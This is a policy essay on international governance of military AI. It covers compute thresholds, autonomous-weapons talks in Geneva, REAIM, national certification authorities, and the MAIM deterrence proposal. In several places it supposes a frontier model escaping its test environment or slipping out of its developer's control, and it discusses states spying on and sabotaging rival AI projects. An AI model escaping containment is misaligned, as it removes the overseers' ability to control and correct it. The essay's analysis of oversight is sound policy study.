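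Rules on how military AI is used could fill part of the gap. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed some in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

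Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit rules barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different degrees of machine autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when The Straits Times published *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

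The word "safeguards" in that headline could mislead readers who know it from the IAEA. The measures that The Straits Times describes would address the danger that a machine starts a war by mistake, which a compute threshold would do little to reduce. None of them would limit training compute or send inspectors to a data centre. The two kinds of rule could work together, but neither could replace the other. Outsiders would learn nothing about a new model in a classified laboratory from a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

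### Using the threshold as an alarm

A compute threshold need not lead to a ban. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission and accept further duties, but may finish the training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty in which crossing a threshold would trigger audits, and work would stop only if the risk proved unacceptable.

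The mildest version would require armed forces only to declare large training runs. A defence ministry would tell the agency that it planned a run of, say, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without saying what the model was for or showing anyone the data. Other states would learn of the run before it began and could ask for talks. Under the joint statement that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, governments would meet when systems cross capability thresholds, but tests can show that a system has crossed one only after at least some training. A compute threshold could lead governments to meet earlier.

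Military powers would find a duty to declare large runs much easier to accept than the MIRI draft, because they would have to disclose the size of their largest runs but could keep the models. They would also have less reason to cheat. A state that secretly trains a frontier model under a ban may be the only one to have it, while a state that hides a run it was allowed to carry out gains only secrecy.

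A duty to declare large training runs would provide warning but would not prevent anything by itself. If China declared a very large military run, the United States might respond with a larger one. Under a ban, each side at least gets something in return for its restraint, because its rival must stop too. The threshold for declaring runs would also need to be fairly high to avoid overwhelming the agency with reports, but better training methods would keep lowering the amount of compute that deserved attention.

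### Would states accept the rule?

The obvious objection is that no military power would sign. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says the US and Chinese governments regard AI as an essential part of their rivalry and expect it to improve everything from intelligence analysis to targeting. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure restrains development or includes any means of verification or enforcement.

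Even modest limits may be too much for now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would limit China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American AI capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the US-China dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. It also says that a less ambitious plan, under which the two governments would agree on red lines for matters such as cyber operations and military escalation, is more than the next phase can deliver. The MIRI draft would require far more than either plan.

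The draft also makes it hard to leave. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, remove its declared clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable. If other members had credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligence, they could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. The text does not exclude military sites. A nuclear-weapon state is unlikely to agree in advance not to treat an attack on one of its bases as a provocation, and the other members might not dare to attack.

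Finke expects states to prefer an agreement they can leave if their view of the risks changes, and thinks they are more likely to break one that gives them too little freedom. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The cap could rise in stages as safety research advanced. These terms might attract more signatures, but a short notice period would also let a military program return to frontier training sooner. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but a secret program would damage a state's reputation only if someone discovered it.

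Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above the risks that governments accept elsewhere. This explains why a government that shared MIRI's view of the danger might sign their treaty, but it is not evidence that governments will come to share that view.

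Belief in the danger might not be enough either. Finke points out that fear of nuclear war led states to accept IAEA inspections they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive. But it did not lead the nuclear-weapon states to open their own arsenals to the agency.

Scher and colleagues also propose reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They list steps that governments could take immediately, including setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and sharing the locations of large data centres. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is similar to the proposed hotlines. Sharing locations would be harder, because each government would have to decide whether to include its military sites. The list also includes not building covert data centres, since a treaty will be harder to verify if secret sites already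 exist when negotiations begin.

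## The case for separate civilian and military institutions

A government that bars a civilian agency from its defence laboratories may still be willing to negotiate with its rivals over weapons. Supporters of separate institutions would therefore have a civilian agency set rules for developing frontier models, while states with AI weapons and command systems negotiated over them in arms-control forums. Exempting military AI from the agency's rules without creating such forums would leave states with nowhere to negotiate over it.

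Civilian and military AI governance require different people. To audit a training run, an agency needs engineers and the help of national regulators. Weapons talks need officers and lawyers who know the laws of war, and each government expects concessions from its rival in return for its own. Having separate bodies can also prevent a dispute in one from stopping work in the other. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN already handles civilian and military AI separately.

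### How nuclear diplomacy divides the work

The IAEA checks civilian nuclear material, but the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their arsenals through treaties with each other. The last of these, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could send its own officials to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, without the IAEA's involvement.

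Two rivals let each other's inspectors into missile and bomber bases, which neither had opened to the IAEA, because each got the same access in return. This is good evidence for separating civilian and military institutions.

Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. IAEA safeguards continued, so separating the institutions did protect the civilian side. But the world's two largest arsenals lost their last agreed limits, and the IAEA had no authority to step in.

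New START counted warheads on missiles and bombers, but even while it was in force, neither it nor IAEA safeguards limited the plutonium and enriched uranium that the United States and Russia could make for weapons. Governments have discussed a treaty to end such production since the 1990s without concluding one. A general-purpose model in a defence laboratory is in a similar position to this material, because a ministry can use it to make many things, only some of which are weapons.

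### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The most developed forum for military AI is the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments adopted the convention in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention's 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

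In September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings spread over three years, the group adopted a report on what a future instrument might contain. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the report the following week, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report includes a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility, but he did not mention inspections.

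Austria's delegate said at the same session that the agreed report had lost important paragraphs after a few delegations demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and he wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

The convention's Review Conference took up the report in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference president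 said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The group now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

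A binding protocol would still be hard to verify. A weapon's autonomy depends on how it behaves, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a particular attack. A software update may be enough to let a drone that requires its operator's approval attack without it. New START inspectors could count missiles and warheads, but an inspector cannot tell from looking at a drone how its software will treat a target.

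### Principles and resolutions for other military AI

Most military AI systems are not autonomous weapons. Software that plans supply routes or sorts intelligence falls outside the expert group's work, and the forums that do cover it rely on voluntary commitments.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. They bring together governments, companies, academics and campaigners. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague, to which the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. A similar number, this time without China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the roughly 85 governments present signed the declaration of principles, and the United States and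 China did not. The summits also produced a commission of experts, which published recommendations in 2025. No REAIM text provides for inspections.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons. States that endorse it promise to test their systems throughout their life cycles, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state judges its own compliance.

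Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, and no single state can block a resolution there. The Assembly held two votes on military AI in December 2025, which Bruun and colleagues record:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6, including the United States, Russia and Israel | 7, including China |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5, including the United States, Russia and Israel | 5 |

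The United States had voted for the weapons resolution a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new administration in Washington and partly to rising international tension. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee. These majorities are very large, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states on such matters, and two of the leading military powers voted against both texts in 2025.

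The resolution on AI in the military domain scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, open to all states and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The exchanges were meant for states to share views on the secretary-general's report summarising governments' opinions. Only 31 states had sent him their views on military AI in general, while states had made 73 submissions in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on military AI in general.

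In that report, many states wanted to regulate the "application and use of AI, rather than […] the technology itself". They also wanted governance to cover a system's whole life, including design and development. These aims are compatible for a targeting program, because its developers know its purpose from the start, but they conflict for a general-purpose model, whose developers may train it for months before anyone has chosen an application.

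### Where a military forum could sit

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), published by the UN's disarmament office, sets out three options for where to govern military AI: the UN's existing disarmament bodies, a new UN agency, and arrangements outside the UN such as REAIM and the Political Declaration. Unal and Richard wrote in their own names, and South Korea, which helped to found REAIM, paid for the research.

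States already belong to the existing bodies and send experienced diplomats to them. But the expert group needs consensus, and the General Assembly can outvote objectors but cannot bind them. Bruun and colleagues mention another route. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the UN's forums and wrote their own treaties, in 1997 and 2008. Neither treaty includes the United States, Russia or China, yet both have led many other armies to give up the weapons. This would work less well for frontier AI, because few countries can train the most capable models, and a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the training it was meant to control.

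Arrangements outside the UN are quick to set up, and a small group of like-minded states can agree on more. But some governments told the secretary-general that such initiatives might fragment the effort and undermine more inclusive talks. The fall in support between Seoul and A Coruña also suggests a forum that depends on goodwill can lose its most important members within two years.

A new UN agency could have permanent staff, technical expertise and, if its members agreed, inspectors. But states would have to negotiate its founding treaty, and those states would include the governments that refused a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Unal and Richard also suggest adapting more modest tools from disarmament, such as confidence-building measures and the timely exchange of information. These would help in a crisis but would not give outsiders access to a laboratory.

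### A ministry trains a general-purpose model

Suppose a defence ministry uses its own engineers and data centre to train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. It wants one system that can translate documents, write software, plan supply routes and summarise intelligence, and it has no plans to sell the model or put it in a weapon. The finished model turns out to be very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids.

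| Forum | During training | If the ministry later lets the model choose a drone's targets |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | No jurisdiction, because the state is building the model for military use | No jurisdiction |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | Outside its subject, because the model is not a weapon | The drone is within its subject, but no binding rules exist yet |
| REAIM | Voluntary principles, if the state signed them | The same |
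| Political Declaration | Voluntary principles, if the state endorsed them | The same |
| UN exchanges on military AI | Discussion only | Discussion only, and the UN handles autonomous weapons separately |

Nobody outside the ministry has the right to see the training run or test the model. The ministry can truthfully tell the civilian agency that the model is military and the expert group that it is not a weapon.

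The Political Declaration comes closest to covering the model, since it applies to more than weapons and calls for testing throughout a system's life. But it also calls on states to give each system explicit, well-defined uses, and a general-purpose model is valuable because it has no fixed list of uses. The ministry could test it thoroughly for translation and planning without looking for the skill that makes it dangerous. If the ministry did find that skill, the declaration would not require it to tell anyone.

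If a model were later used in a weapon, the experts in Geneva would examine only part of the system. They would ask whether a commander could control a drone that used the model and whether the drone could tell a soldier from a civilian. They would have no reason to ask how much compute was used to train the model or whether it had tried to escape its test environment. They might never consider a model that attacks a power grid through its software.

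Supporters of the split can answer that this is a fault in today's forums and that states could create a better one. The best version would borrow from New START. The few governments able to train frontier models would declare their large military training runs to one another and send their own officials to inspect each other's data centres. This would match the civilian agency's rules without admitting civilian inspectors. However, no governments are negotiating such an arrangement.

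### Ways to close the gap

A referral duty would be the simplest link between the two institutions. If the civilian agency learned of a large training run and the state said the run was military, the agency would have to refer the case to a military forum, which would have to respond by a deadline. At least one body would then have to consider the ministry's model. But the agency can refer only the runs it discovers, and the forum needs the power to act on them. If the forum works by consensus, the state under suspicion could block any response.

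The charter could add a default rule that civilian rules apply to any training run until a military forum accepts responsibility for it. The ministry could then no longer avoid both bodies by giving each a different answer. States could still defeat the rule by setting up a weak military forum that accepted every case without examining it. To prevent that, the charter would have to set minimum standards for the forum. Negotiating those standards would reopen the dispute that the split was supposed to avoid, over how much outsiders may see of military programs.

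A shared technical secretariat would go further. One staff of engineers would keep the records of chips and training runs for both institutions and report to two separate councils. In the earlier example, a country has bought 500,000 advanced chips and its companies account for 430,000. If its defence ministry declared 50,000 to the military forum, each institution might find nothing wrong with the figures it received. A secretariat that held both sets of figures would see that 20,000 chips were missing, enough to train the trillion-parameter model in about three months. It would know to ask about the shortfall, which might have an innocent explanation, such as broken chips or spares in storage.

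The same records would make the secretariat an attractive target for spies. Defence ministries would worry that engineers who both visited companies and handled military declarations might carry secrets between the two, or that a rival had placed an agent among them. A country that left the military forum in a dispute might also expel the shared staff, which would stop civilian inspections too. IAEA safeguards survived the end of New START partly because the two systems shared no staff or records.

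The two institutions could instead share only their methods. They would count chips and compute in the same way but keep separate staff and records. Each would publish a yearly total for each country, and anyone could add the two totals and compare the sum with the country's known purchases. This would reveal little beyond the size of a military program, though some governments would object even to that. It would also reveal a shortfall only after the year ended, when a three-month training run might have finished months earlier.

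## The case for certified national oversight of military AI

A defence ministry that bars foreign engineers from its laboratory usually admits some of its own country's auditors, lawyers and safety inspectors. Supporters of certified national oversight would build on this access. States would agree on a common standard for military AI, and each would apply it through a national authority with security-cleared staff. An outside body would judge each authority without seeing the models, much as Trager and colleagues propose that such a body certify how states regulate civilian AI.

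The main attraction of national oversight is that cleared staff can see everything, so their checks could go deeper than a foreign inspector's. In the earlier example of a model adapted to intercepted messages, cleared staff could read the messages, which an intelligence service would be very unlikely to show a foreigner. The drawback is that other countries would have to trust the result.

### How certification would work

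No such scheme exists for AI, but the example of the defence ministry that trained a trillion-parameter model for its own use can show how one might work.

States would first write the standard. It might require the ministry to register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, keep the model on an isolated network, test it at set points for a list of dangerous abilities, and report any escape. The wording has to be exact enough for two authorities with the same test results to reach the same verdict. Official language is often less exact. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in US defence and intelligence, calls for systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which is so loose that an auditor could hardly fail anyone. The memorandum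 also orders officials to draw up standard test methods, which may be more precise.

The national authority would need its own budget, the power to stop a training run, and a head the program's commander cannot dismiss. An authority working through the standard's list would test the model for skill at attacking power grids, a test the ministry had no reason to run.

As evidence, the authority would collect training logs, chip inventories, test results and reports of security failures. Armed forces already keep some records of this kind. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since September 2026, that requires Pentagon software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test code. The rules cover AI-assisted coding, not the training of frontier models, but an authority could ask for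 similar records.

The authority would tell foreigners very little. Its yearly certificate might state that the ministry had carried out two registered runs, that both had passed, one after the authority ordered changes, and that one model had briefly escaped its test environment. It would leave out the models' purposes, capabilities and locations. A separate note could explain the cause of the escape so that other laboratories could avoid the same mistake.

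Outside auditors would then examine the authority by reading the law that created it, checking its staffing and budget, interviewing its inspectors and reviewing redacted files. They could also give it an unclassified model with a dangerous ability planted in it and see whether the authority's testers found that ability. This would be a good test of competence, but it would reveal little about honesty, because an authority could pass and still lie about its own country's models.

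If the auditors found serious faults, they would give the state a deadline to fix them, then suspend the certificate and finally withdraw it. Withdrawal has to have consequences for the state. Allies could stop sharing models with the ministry or refuse to connect its systems to theirs. A rival state shares nothing with the ministry, so it has nothing to withhold. It would probably assume the worst about the program and speed up its own.

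### How allies recognise each other's military aircraft

The closest working example is military airworthiness, the practice of ensuring that military aircraft are safe to fly. The Chicago Convention exempts state aircraft, so ICAO does not audit how a country maintains its bombers, and for a long time many air forces approved their own aircraft.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. An independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found grave flaws in the aircraft's safety case, the document that was supposed to show it was safe to fly. He also found that cuts and reorganisation had distracted Britain's Ministry of Defence from safety. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, which is separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft but is still part of the ministry.

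European governments have gone further and written common rules. Since 2008 their national military authorities have met in a forum at the EU's European Defence Agency and have adapted the EU's civil aviation rules into the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs). These cover aircraft design, certification and maintenance, and the training and licensing of engineers. They have no legal force until a state writes them into its own regulations. Australia has also based its military aviation regulations on them.

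Before one authority relies on another's approvals, it goes through a process called recognition. It asks detailed questions about the other authority's legal powers, independence, staff and procedures, studies the answers, and may visit. If it is satisfied, it states which kinds of approval it will accept without inspecting every aircraft again. One country's air force could then, for example, send a transport plane to a maintenance firm that another country's authority had approved.

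Allies have good reasons to recognise one another's certifications. They often fly the same aircraft and save money by sharing parts and repairs. They also have agreements for exchanging secrets, and their troops travel in each other's planes, so they tend to discover bad work. Even so, recognition does not come naturally. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had to order his own armed services to accept one another's clearances for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under his memo, a service may no longer repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

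Rivals lack most of the reasons allies have to trust each other's certificates, but the bigger difference is who a false certificate harms. An air force that certifies an unsafe aircraft endangers its own crews, so its allies can assume that it wants the certificate to be right. The same is true of some AI rules, such as those on containment, which a ministry has a selfish interest in testing honestly because it doesn't want its model to escape. It may have no such interest in reporting that its model exceeds an agreed limit on cyberattack skills, since it may have built the model for those skills. Certification between rivals is therefore more believable for safety practices than for limits on what a model can do.

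### What states already check

The oldest relevant duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Each state does its own review and need not publish the result. Only a minority of states have publicly described a regular procedure. The reviewing lawyers might examine a general-purpose AI model once an army puts it in a targeting system, but nobody has to review its training before then.

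The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012, and its last known update was in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it meets specific exemptions, as the Pentagon explains on its DoD ManTech website. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as the official in charge of the 2023 update told Breaking Defense.

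The review may seldom happen. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need".

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops. He credited the 2023 rules with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and allow people to stop them (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

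The directive also leaves out much of military AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, which would make it hard even to start writing a common standard.

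American rules for national-security AI in general are broader. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra checks for other high-impact ones. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. It orders a new governance policy, also within 90 days, and a classified annex. NSPM-11 covers models that agencies buy, adapt or build themselves, so it applies to frontier models. But its main aim is faster adoption. It sets no compute threshold and gives no outside body a role. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes it for giving "lip service" to rights and privacy.

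Congress has come closer to overseeing the models themselves. LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights provisions of the 2026 defence act including a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and a steering committee on the future of AI.

| Rule | AI weapons | A general-purpose model in use | Training of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes | Only as part of a weapon, means or method of warfare | No |
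| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Only as part of such a weapon | No |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Yes | General principles for models that agencies build, with no threshold |

China has published far less. It joined Additional Protocol I in 1983, so Article 36 binds it. In a 2021 paper on military AI, it urged states to keep weapons under human control and ensure that new ones comply with international law. The paper does not explain which Chinese office carries out Article 36 reviews or what it can forbid, and China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. The two countries do have some common ground to build on. In 2018 China told the UN's expert group that one feature of the autonomous weapons of concern was that nobody could stop them once they had started, and the American directive also calls for people to be able to stop a weapon. But China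 listed this alongside several other features, which made its definition very narrow, and neither text covers the training of frontier AI models.

### The supervised party appoints the supervisor

A defence minister who dislikes a supervisor's findings can often cut the supervisor's staff. The Pentagon has an office that oversees the testing of new weapons independently of the services that want them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later recovered in part. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the testing office could no longer oversee its 173 programs as thoroughly. Some staff had to cover weapons they had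 no expertise in, and they told the auditors that forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

Oversight of AI is weaker still. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. These answers do not prove that the systems are unsafe, because the principles come from a non-binding memo and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

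Congress may further weaken the separation between those who want the weapons and those who test them. A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to carry out operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Companies are unlikely to make up for a weak authority. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon retaliated with what Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal court later blocked the label. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no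 company can disable a system they depend on.

The public knows about the weakened test office because the GAO answers to Congress and not to the Pentagon. A certified authority could have the same protection if the legislature appointed its head and the minister could not change its budget. This would work only where the legislature is independent too. It would also create an imbalance, because auditors would find published evidence of American failings but none of Chinese ones. The Fudan analysis shows that Chinese scholars can study American policy in detail, while Americans have no comparable Chinese document to read. American openness also has limits. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", but did not publish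 the revision.

### Telling a sound certificate from a false one

Even a well-designed authority faces the problem that an honest certificate and a dishonest one look alike. Suppose a government believes there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival's program breaks the standard. A rival that keeps the rules would get a clean certificate 95 per cent of the time. One that breaks them but controls its own authority would get one 90 per cent of the time. After seeing a clean certificate, the government should put the chance of a breach at:

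(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 29 per cent

The certificate provides almost no information. If audits cut a cheat's chance of getting a clean certificate to 40 per cent, the same calculation would give about 15 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a certificate's value depends on how hard it is to obtain a false one.

Reciprocal audits are the most promising way to increase that difficulty. Each rival would send experts to examine the other's authority, with equal rights and equal numbers of visits, as under New START. Argentina and Brazil went further in 1991 by creating a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. The two had been rivals with secretive nuclear programs, but by then they had returned to civilian rule and were on better terms than the United States and China are now.

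Auditors would also have few files to sample. If a ministry carried out five large runs in a year, falsified one file and let auditors choose two, the auditors would have a 40 per cent chance of picking the false one, and they might not recognise that it was false. The files would not include a run that the authority had never listed, so finding it would take other evidence, such as intelligence or records produced by the chips.

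The head of the national authority and the program's commander could also be required to sign the certificate by name, with criminal penalties under domestic law for a false statement. An official who expects a later government to open the archives may refuse to sign a false certificate, and a sudden resignation would alert outsiders. The threat of prosecution is weak if the state's leadership ordered the lie, because it also controls the prosecutors.

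Whistleblower channels under certified national oversight have a clear advantage over those in the MIRI draft. Staff could report a hidden run to cleared officials of their own country without revealing secrets to foreigners, so more of them might come forward. Because the national authority might bury a complaint, staff would also need a way to reach the outside auditors, perhaps limited to a warning that a certificate was wrong, which would be enough to justify an extra audit. A hostile intelligence service could send false warnings, so the auditors would have to investigate each one before accepting it.

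Supporters can also defend certification as a first stage before inspection. Inspectors who arrive years later cannot reconstruct a training run that nobody recorded, but a national authority would have kept the logs and trained people to read them. Allies could begin among themselves, as they did with aircraft, and publish the standard for others to adopt. But governments might then cite their certificates as a reason to keep inspectors out permanently. A treaty could make certificates expire after, say, five years unless the state accepted some inspection of its sites, though a state that chose certification to avoid inspectors might let its certificate lapse.

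## The case that major powers will not admit inspectors

Every plan described so far requires a government to show outsiders something about its military AI, even if only a chip count or its own supervisors' files. Sceptics expect the major powers to refuse. They argue that a government will hide any program that it expects to give it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist it. Governments would therefore let the agency inspect only military AI from which they expect little.

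President Trump made the leading state's argument in September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington. He said the United States was ahead of China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A state that is behind might refuse because inspectors might confirm how far behind it is, and because an agreed limit might keep it there. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

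A longer lead over China might not make the United States more willing to admit inspectors. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply "the larger, the better". These conversations were informal, but they suggest that no lead would feel large enough to make openness safe.

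New START looks like a counterexample, since the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors into missile bases. But neither could expect to win by striking first, so letting the other side count its missiles cost it little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic of a first strike in a formula. Let D be the damage from retaliation, I the upfront cost of acting, and π the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can respond. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than:

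V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose a country would lose 1 unit by striking first and 100 units if its rival retaliated. If the strike has a 5 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 1,920 units to justify it. At 90 per cent, about 12 units are enough. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, could not strike back, because the winner would dominate it in every field. Waiting is also dangerous, because an AI that escaped the winner's control would ruin both countries.

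This reasoning depends on there being one race with one winner. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races and care more about using AI across their economy. If so, China has less to hide than the sceptics suppose. But some Americans suspect that this emphasis is a cover for a secret AGI program, and without inspections Beijing would struggle to prove them wrong.

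### Deterrence as a substitute for inspection

If governments will not admit inspectors to their AI programs, rivals can still spy on those programs and threaten to sabotage them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the moratorium.

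Under MAIM, each state watches for attempts by rivals to gain sole control of superintelligence. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. Intelligence agencies would look for it by spying on companies and government projects.

A state that found a rival's AI project would threaten to sabotage it, and could escalate in steps. It might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, move on to open attacks on a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. A government that expected to lose a project before it produced results would have less reason to start it. It might also choose research methods that alarmed its rivals less.

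Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that such threats are credible today because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also say that MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The lack of a second-strike capability therefore matters less than it would for a threat to retaliate.

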